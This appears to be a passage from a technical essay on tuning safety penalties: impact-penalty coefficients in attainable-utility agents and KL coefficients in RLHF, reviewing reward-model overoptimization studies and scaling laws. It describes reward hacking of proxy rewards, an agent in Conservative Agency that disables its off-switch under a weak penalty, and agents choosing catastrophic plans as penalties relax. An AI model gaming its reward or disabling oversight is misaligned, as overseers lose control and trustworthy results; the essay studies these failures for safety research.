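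|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial job | 0.3 | 1 | **0.10** | **0.19** | 0.22 |
| Full job | 0.5 | 4 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Catastrophe | 1.0 | 8 | −0.60 | 0.11 | **0.33** |

The partial job overtakes doing nothing at R = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The full job would overtake the partial job at R = 3/0.2 = 15, but the catastrophe overtakes the partial job earlier, at R = 7/0.7 = 10. No value of R, and so no value of λ, makes the full job the best plan.

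Designers who started with a strict penalty and gradually relaxed it would first see the agent do nothing, then do part of the job harmlessly. Because the job was incomplete, they would relax the penalty a little more. Just above R = 10, the agent would choose the catastrophe, and they would have had no warning from its earlier behavior.

The buffer condition does rule this case out. The full job is only 0.2 better than the partial job, so even a buffer of zero requires catastrophes to have five times the full job's impact, and here they have only twice as much. If the catastrophe's impact were 40, the condition would guarantee a buffer of 1, and the agent would choose the full job for any R between 15 and 72.

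A constraint would work in the original example, since the agent would choose the full job for any allowance from 4 up to 8. This differs from the KL penalty, where a cap and a matching coefficient give the same optimal policy. The reason is that a language model can mix its answers in any proportion, while this agent has to choose one plan from a list.

Letting the agent choose randomly between plans would not help. Suppose the constraint limited its average impact to 4. A 4/7 chance of the partial job and a 3/7 chance of the catastrophe would meet that limit, with an average utility of 0.6, which is higher than the full job's utility. A constraint on impact therefore has to apply to every plan separately, because a limit on the average would allow a 43% chance of catastrophe.

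### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem needs an upper limit on utility. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost any scaled penalty would permit it, so he preferred a constraint. TurnTrout replied that the theorem assumes utilities between 0 and 1, and that there are good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints, but did not list them there.

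Hobson's plan would indeed be unable to overtake inaction before R = 10⁵⁰ if its utility were at most 1. But if designers get utilities into this range by dividing by the largest possible reward, they also shrink the differences between reasonable plans. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1,000 times what it was in the earlier example. The range of reasonable utilities falls from 0.3 to 0.0003, and a buffer of 2 now requires catastrophes to have 10,000 times the impact of reasonable plans. (If the task reward has no upper limit, designers can't rescale it this way at all.)

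Designers also need to know that catastrophes have much more impact than reasonable plans. TurnTrout admits that designers' reasoning about the ratio between the two will stay informal, but considers it better than a vague sense that the penalty is probably severe enough. The size of this ratio depends on how designers measure impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which noticeably changes the planets' orbits after a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone has a trivial impact by comparison. A catastrophe could then have less impact than an ordinary task, and no allowance would permit the task while ruling out the catastrophe.

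Chaotic environments cause a similar problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that where small disturbances grow, as in weather, almost any action leads to a very different world from inaction and so has a large measured impact. The agent does nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may make the penalty too weak to prevent harm. In the theorem's terms, the impact ratio is close to 1 and the utility range can't exceed 1, so no positive buffer is possible. A better predictor doesn't solve this, because an agent that foresees consequences in more detail will find that even more of its actions have a large impact.

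Attainable utility is meant to be less sensitive to such details, because it measures what the agent could achieve and not where everything is. It can still badly underestimate the impact of a catastrophe, as the one-step version in *Conservative Agency* did with the off-switch. That agent left the switch alone only at values of λ too large for it to finish any task. A designer who started with a large λ and lowered it until the agent finished would therefore get an agent that had disabled its off-switch. (Attainable utility also has loopholes, such as an agent building another agent to act for it.)

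The starting value has to be safe as well. TurnTrout gives the example of a team that has proved a buffer of 1 and plans to start at R = 1, raising it modestly until the results are good. This plan is unsafe because the buffer only relates two allowances to each other and doesn't show that R = 1 is below the point at which a catastrophe becomes optimal. He suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, a catastrophe can't be the best plan until R reaches that catastrophe's impact, so this start is safe as long as every catastrophe has more impact than making one paperclip.

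Starting strict is also safe only if inaction is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where a very large λ would be dangerous because doing nothing probably means a crash. The designers would first have to find another safe default, such as pulling over, and measure impact relative to that.

The buffer determines how large the steps can be. With a buffer of 1, designers can double R each time without skipping the whole safe range. If the agent first becomes useful at an allowance of a million paperclips, they need about 20 doublings instead of about a million steps of one paperclip each. After each step, they must also judge correctly whether the agent's work is good enough, because the theorem doesn't guarantee safety if they keep relaxing the penalty after the agent has a reasonable plan. The theorem also covers only a fixed list of plans.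 If the agent becomes more capable or moves to a new environment, new plans become available, and one of them could be a catastrophe with less impact than any on the old list.

### λ in the SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides some experimental evidence about how λ affects trained agents in a more complex environment than the early gridworlds. It tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on its large grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end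 of an episode with how they would have been without the agent.

The early gridworld experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals to measure attainable utility, while these used only one. For the first 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and the researchers trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number served as the auxiliary reward. They spent the next million steps training a second network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. For the remaining 3.9 million steps they trained the agent on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. (They did not divide the penalty by a scale, so these values aren't comparable with the λ of 0.67 in the gridworlds.)

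The table compares the resulting agents with ones trained by PPO on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build gray cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build gray cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

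The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks and lowered the reward on only one. Turner and colleagues suspect that it sometimes helped the agent learn, because agents with the penalty learned the easy building task faster than PPO did without it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs on the easy building task, the same settings produced just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. The researchers generally trained on four randomly generated sets of eight environments for each task, and Turner notes that performance seemed to vary with the set. They also tested each agent in the environments it had trained in. When every training episode used a new environment, side effects tended to be higher, though still below PPO's.

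A simpler penalty, based on how much the grid differed from its starting state, often led to fewer side effects. But with it the agent earned less reward on every task, and usually none on the task where yellow cells kept appearing. When the environment changes by itself, a penalty on any change also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause.

Turner and colleagues also varied the final value of λ on the easy building task, trying 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent was more cautious at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving. So the coefficient had to be right to within roughly a factor of ten for the agent to do anything. Designers can manage that if they can run many simulations, but it is harder if each attempt takes place in the real world.

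These results don't test the buffer theorem. SafeLife scores damage to green patterns, which its designers knew to look for, and it offers no plan that earns far more reward than the intended one by causing a disaster. The experiments show that a penalty on changes in attainable utility can prevent careless damage with little loss of performance. They don't show that the same λ would stop an agent from causing a catastrophe that earned a high reward.

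### Raising λ in training and lowering it between deployments

SafeLife also seems to contradict the advice to start strict, since λ rose a hundredfold during training. Turner explains that a low early λ lets the agent focus on learning the task, and that the rising penalty then pushes it to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If λ is too large while the agent is still unskilled, the agent doesn't have time to adapt and learns to do nothing, which always has a penalty of zero. The comparisons don't include a run with λ fixed at 0.1 from the start, so it isn't clear how much the gradual increase mattered.

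The two procedures solve different problems. A training schedule helps the learning algorithm find a good policy for the final λ, and the intermediate values matter only as steps toward it. TurnTrout's theorem assumes that the agent finds the best plan, and concerns which plan is best at each allowance. Lowering λ between deployments protects the world from that plan when the designers don't know at what allowance catastrophes begin.

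Designers could use both. They could train one agent in simulation with λ rising to 5, deploy it, and see whether it does anything useful. If not, they could train a new agent with λ rising only to 1, then another with λ rising to 0.5, and so on. The penalty would start weak and rise during each agent's training, but its final strength would fall from one deployed agent to the next. In SafeLife, the first agents wouldn't move, and useful ones would appear by λ = 0.1. When an agent doesn't move, though, inaction may be the best policy at that λ, or training may have failed to find a better one.

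In Kakkar and colleagues' database experiment, the KL coefficient β started at 0.005 and fell to zero, the opposite of SafeLife's schedule for λ. The two penalties' baselines explain much of the difference. A strong KL penalty keeps a language model close to a reference policy that can already do useful work, so starting strict slows its learning without making it useless, whereas a strong power penalty keeps an agent close to inaction, so it may never learn the task.

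Starting training with a small λ is acceptable only when mistakes in training are harmless, as they are in a simulation. Turner and colleagues warn that their method restrains the agent's final policy, and that the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. An agent that has to learn in the real world would be least restrained when it was least skilled, but a stronger early penalty might keep it from learning anything.

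## The view that the KL coefficient only decides where optimization stops

In TurnTrout's argument, the strength of the penalty decides which plan an agent chooses. In language-model training, it may only decide where optimization stops. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models with different KL coefficients (β) and plotted true reward against KL divergence. The runs all lay on the same curve, and a larger β just made a run stop earlier on it. If this holds in general, β only sets how far the model moves from where it started, and developers could get the same true reward by dropping the penalty and ending training sooner.

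### A reward model in place of people

Researchers have to measure true reward many times during training to see where it begins to fall, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

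They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and they keep the one with the highest proxy score.

Best-of-n sampling also moves the output away from the reference policy, and the KL divergence has an exact formula. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the reference policy's answers. Picking the best of n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, which works out to

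KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000, and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. With 100 samples, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge. Single prompts are noisier than the averages that the researchers analyzed. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

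### Two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, true reward first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues described this with two formulas. They set the reference policy's average reward to zero and used d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. For best-of-n sampling,

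true reward = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning,

true reward = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, a is how quickly true reward rises at first, and b is how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

Setting the slope of the true reward to zero gives the peak for each method. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b·d.

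With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at about 1.8, where d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. If b were 0.3 instead, the peak would be at d ≈ 10.3, or about 106 nats. Because a/b is in an exponent, the KL divergence at the peak can be five times as large for a proxy that is only somewhat more robust.

This matters because, in the reinforcement learning runs, b fell smoothly as proxies got larger, while a was nearly the same for every proxy. The best stopping point also depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new scaling law for that relationship.

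Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the result when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula had a weaker test because they chose it after seeing all the data. They could only check that a curve fitted to the early part of a run extended well to the rest. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope approaches infinity.

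Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of true reward. The proxy then overstates the improvement, but true reward keeps rising. Heavy-tailed noise, the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is another possible cause.

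The formula also suggests how much a developer could gain by collecting new comparisons during training and replacing the proxy. Suppose the model covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy at each stage and the same a and b throughout. Each stage adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is d(a − b·log d + b·log k), and the peak moves to k times the original distance. With four proxies, the peak would come at 16 times the original KL divergence. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for the total but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

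### What changing β did

All of these curves come from runs with β = 0. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty, but leveled off when β was large enough.

A penalized run that settled at a given KL divergence from the initial model had about the same true reward as an unpenalized run passing through that divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping.

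The proxy reward did depend on β. At the same KL divergence, it was higher in penalized runs than in unpenalized ones. This is expected, because the best policy for a given β has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence from the reference policy, whereas the unpenalized objective doesn't take that divergence into account. But the true reward was not measurably higher. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and true reward, so a developer who could see only the proxy reward would have been more misled with the penalty than without it. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but may take more training steps.

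If the early-stopping view is right, the fitted curve shows how accurately developers need to choose β. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so it can be written as c·d. The penalized objective is then c·d − β·d², which is highest at d = c/(2β), so halving β doubles d and quadruples the KL divergence. Combining this with the reinforcement learning formula gives the same percentages whatever the values of a, b and c.

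| β, relative to the best value | KL divergence, relative to the best | Gain in true reward, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1/16 | 60% |
| 2 times | 1/4 | 85% |
| The best value | 1 | 100% |
| Half | 4 times | 61% |
| A quarter | 16 times | −155% |

A β four times too large still gives more than half of the possible improvement, while one four times too small leaves the model much worse than the reference policy. These figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on training continuing until the model settles and on the formula holding over the whole range. But developers who are unsure about β still have a reason to choose a larger value.

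Gao and colleagues warn that their result on β could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the other settings of the training run. One reason for caution is that PPO may already have had some of the effect intended for the KL penalty. PPO limits how much the model can change in each update, which acts as a penalty on distance from a recent version of the model and also slows movement away from the reference policy. The researchers noticed that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

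Two policies with the same true reward can also behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of using language models as predictors, accepts that explicit penalties often improve little on stopping training at a KL threshold. But it points out that the penalized models' higher proxy reward implies they learned a different policy. An average score can't show whether that policy makes the same mistakes, or how it would act on unfamiliar prompts.

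### KL divergence across optimization methods

A KL budget that suits one optimization method can be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak performance and to decline from it. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the reference policy, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, and some of that change has little to do with reward.

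Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. Changes to a model can greatly increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward. A small, well-targeted change can also alter the model's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

Plotting true reward against proxy reward made the two methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak in true reward. So the claim that true reward depends only on KL divergence applies to runs of one algorithm with different values of β, and it doesn't imply that 20 nats of KL divergence is equally safe regardless of how the model was optimized.

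### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization, have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods still overoptimize.

These algorithms rearrange the formula for the best penalized policy so that the reward r(y) equals β · log( q(y)/p₀(y) ) plus a constant. The language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, and training adjusts the model until the implied rewards match people's choices. For the implied rewards of two answers to differ by 2, the logarithm of their relative odds has to differ by 2/β from its value under the reference policy. That is 4 at β = 0.5 and 40 at β = 0.05, so a smaller β pushes the model further from the reference policy.

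Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used three algorithms and seven values of the KL coefficient, β, and had GPT-4 judge how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When β was lower, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence grew.

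The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish its exact form. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for win rates near 50%.

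*RePO* (2025) reports a similar fit for a preference-learning method that has no reference model. The fit replaces d with the average margin by which the model favors preferred answers over rejected ones. The rise and fall can therefore appear even when nobody measures KL divergence.

The choice of algorithm also affected the curve. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, overoptimized less than the other two algorithms and stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimization. Correcting for summary length also changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimization.

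Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fact that very different models can fit the same preference data equally well. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on how the model treats A relative to B. A model that gives A and B half the time each fits the data perfectly, but so does one that nearly always gives C, which no annotator has seen. In a small simulation, the algorithms shifted a substantial share of probability to sequences outside their data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

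### Later tests of the early-stopping view

If β only sets the stopping point, reducing it should improve true reward until runs start to pass the peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested five values between 0.1 and 0.002 while training models to write stories. During training, a language model judged pairs of new stories, and a larger gold model, with 32 billion parameters, rated the results. The best rating rose from about 378 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

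So none of the five values was clearly too small for that judge and that length of training. For these runs, Raychev and colleagues kept only smoothed KL figures, which aren't reliable enough to show whether the runs shared one curve. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee good stories. In another of their experiments, 94% of the stories from one highly rated model began with the same line.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the best β changed with the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, but with a 70-billion-parameter one it held up much better. This fits the early-stopping view, because performance should peak later with a larger reward model. But on one benchmark, the score was highest at the lowest β. GPT-4 judged that benchmark and had also supplied the preferences for the reward models, so optimizing harder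 for GPT-4's preferences raised the score. A developer who chose β by that benchmark alone would have set it too low.

There is also evidence against the view. If a penalty were just a way to stop early, adding one to runs that already stop early should not help. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for models that follow general instructions in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stopped runs early based on the win rate in training. The table gives the percentage of test answers that GPT-4.1 nano preferred to a reference answer.

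| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |

The penalized models did better at every size, by 4 to 9 points. Part of the difference may be luck, because the researchers tried up to five values of β and reported the best, while the unpenalized setup had no β to tune. But they tried only two values for the largest model, so selection is unlikely to explain all of its 8.6-point difference. The training algorithm may be a better explanation, because Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers. Their algorithm therefore had no equivalent of PPO's limit on each change, so the explicit penalty could have a larger effect.

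The experiments also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, a smaller KL coefficient β should achieve anything that resets can. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), so eight rounds at β = 0.4 lead to the same best policy as one round at β = 0.05.

In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, against 62.2% with a tuned fixed β, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Its true reward was also higher at the same KL divergence than with any fixed β tested. Resets helped in three of the four models tested and made almost no difference in the fourth. Ackermann and colleagues think that training for a long time between resets leads the model to parameter settings where small changes barely affect the reward, and that the proxy is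 more accurate there.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives another case where true reward depended on more than KL divergence. Models trained with KL penalties of various strengths began to overoptimize at smaller divergences than models trained to avoid answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

The shared curve that Gao and colleagues found is therefore best read as a result about β in one PPO setup. Other choices change how much true reward a model gets at a given KL divergence, and in Ackermann and colleagues' runs the penalty did better than early stopping. The view still helps explain why a β that works with one reward model or training length can fail with another.

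### Whether stronger models peak sooner

Developers would save a lot of work if they could find a safe KL divergence with a small model and use it for a larger one. Whether a setting carries over to more capable agents also matters for λ, because a power penalty has to keep working as agents improve.

Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. True reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger model also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps.

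Rafailov and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter ones were less prone to it. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and in direct alignment algorithms the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger model improves both the policy and the reward model. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, but it provides little evidence about a stronger policy optimizing a fixed reward.

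Raychev and colleagues held the judge fixed and varied the size of the model being trained. With a judge that wrote out its reasoning, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best gold rating near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model at around step 130. With a judge that gave only its verdict, larger models reached higher ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter model did not peak until step 450.

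These are step counts, not KL divergences, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. Larger models may have found the reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. It does show that a stopping time safe for a small model can be much too late for a larger one.

None of these experiments included a model that deliberately manipulates its reward. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't capable of it, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are.

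## The view that the permitted departure should follow the quality of the reward data

If β only sets how far a model moves from its reference policy, developers still have to decide how far to let it move. Aouad and colleagues argue that the limit depends on how many comparisons went into the reward model, but in their model ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use related mathematics to argue that a very capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They argue that to prevent this, designers must either convey an impractical amount of information about what they want or limit the agent's capabilities.

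In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that training a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model on more comparisons raised true reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to true reward, but collecting four times as many improved it substantially. The constants a and b in their curves didn't change regularly enough with the amount of data for them to state a law.

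### A model of learning from comparisons

Aouad and colleagues reduce the problem to choosing from a large pool of responses. Each response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The candidate answers to a prompt form its admissible set. Each response belongs to this set with probability p, regardless of its reward, so p represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

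The designers have M comparisons between pairs of responses. They choose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come up. The reference policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but it must stay within K nats of the reference policy. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

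gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof treats K and M separately. The limit from K holds however much data there is, and it follows from the formula for the best penalized policy. With β = 1, no policy's average reward minus its KL divergence can exceed log Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(reward). This is true of any reward, including t times the amount by which the true reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, log Z is then t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

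gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most 4σ.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the reward a policy can earn, however large the KL budget is. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and because rewards are independent, they give no information about any other response. A policy that picks a response nobody compared earns μ on average. So a policy can't do better than always choosing the best admissible response among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible.

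For N normal rewards, exp(t · best) is at most the sum of exp(t · reward) over all N, which averages N · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives log N/t + tσ²/2, the earlier expression with log N in place of K. The best of N therefore averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the theorem covers the option of choosing an average response.

### What ten times more data supports

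Suppose p is 0.01. The table gives the KL budget at which the limit from M takes over, and the largest gain possible at that budget. It also gives the β that would produce this divergence if the proxy's scores for the reference policy's answers were normal with a standard deviation of 1, since reweighting the answers by exp(r/β) would then give a divergence of 1/(2β²) nats.

| Comparisons (M) | Useful KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain | Matching β |
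|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 0.22 |
| 10,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ | 0.20 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the KL budget. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by 14% and lowers the matching β by 12%. To double the budget from 7.6 to 15.2 nats, developers would need about 200 million comparisons, 2,000 times the original 100,000.

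Aouad and colleagues construct a favorable case to show that the limit is nearly attainable. The designers take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. The reference policy chooses at random among the ranked responses that are admissible. A trained policy can then draw about exp(K) of those and give the best one, while diverging from the reference policy by no more than K nats. If the annotators are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ranking each response by the share of comparisons it wins works almost as well once M is large.

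Because this design ranks only √(2M) responses, its gain levels off near K = log(p√(2M)), and ten times more data adds 1.15 nats instead of 2.3. The paper's claim that the two bounds on the gain are within a factor of √2 of each other is accurate when M is enormous, but at p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, one bound levels off at 7.6 nats and the other at 1.5. The theory is therefore a much better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be.

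The construction also assumes a reference policy that produces only responses the designers have compared. A language model can produce many more. If the reference policy chose evenly among a million admissible answers, a tuned model that always gave the same one would have a KL divergence from it of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, even if the designers had compared only 2,000 of the million. A cap of 7.6 nats would then prevent the tuned model from making full use of its data.

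The construction also uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply. For any policy, the expected proxy reward therefore equals the expected true reward, so true reward can level off as the budget grows but can't fall. Aouad and colleagues' theorem shows that the extra budget stops helping when the budget grows faster than log(pM). It doesn't establish the risk of overoptimization they warn about, because extra budget can do harm only if the proxy overrates some answers, as real reward models do.

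### Tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each. They paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They varied M by changing the number of prompts, so the proxy with the least data learned from 600 comparisons on two prompts.

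They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each prompt. They applied best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and also reweighted the responses by exp(r/β) to approximate the best penalized policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average true reward at any setting, then fitted four formulas to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak true reward that each formula explains, for four of the ten combinations they tried.

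| Proxy size, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in 33.6% of comparisons, but the pattern was similar. Peak true reward clearly grew much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. In statistical tests, √(log M) fit better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but the tests couldn't distinguish the two formulas for the smallest proxy. The formulas are hard to distinguish because their curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the curves match at both ends of that range, they differ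 by at most about 4% of the total rise.

These fits cover only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues didn't fit a law to the KL divergence at which true reward peaked, or analyze whether true reward then fell or only leveled off. So the experiments support the claim about how much true reward more data can bring, but only the theory supports letting the budget grow as log M. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, so a budget in nats taken from them wouldn't carry over directly to a PPO run.

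### If rewards are neither normal nor independent

The gold model's scores weren't normally distributed. On all four test prompts the researchers examined, low scores formed a longer tail than high ones. This matters little for the upper bound, which only requires the average of exp(t(reward − μ)) to be no more than exp(t²σ²/2). Any reward that stays within a range of width 2σ also meets this condition.

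The square root depends on very high rewards being as rare as they are under a normal distribution. If the frequency of high rewards instead fell off exponentially, the best of N responses would improve in proportion to log N, so each tenfold increase in data would add the same amount of true reward. The budget rule would still hold, because always giving the same one of N equally likely responses means a KL divergence of log N nats from the original model, however the rewards are distributed.

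The assumption that each response's reward is independent of the others is a bigger problem. The researchers tested their proxies on prompts that never appeared in training. If the rewards were really independent, comparisons on the training prompts would not have helped the proxies score answers to the new ones. They did help, so the proxies must have learned features that good answers to different prompts share.

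If the proxy can generalize, the useful budget could exceed the theoretical limit. Suppose true reward depended only on how clearly an answer was written. A proxy that had learned to recognize clarity from the comparisons could rank any number of new responses correctly, so M would no longer limit the useful budget. But a proxy can also generalize badly, for example by overrating long answers. True reward could then start falling well before the model had moved log(pM) nats.

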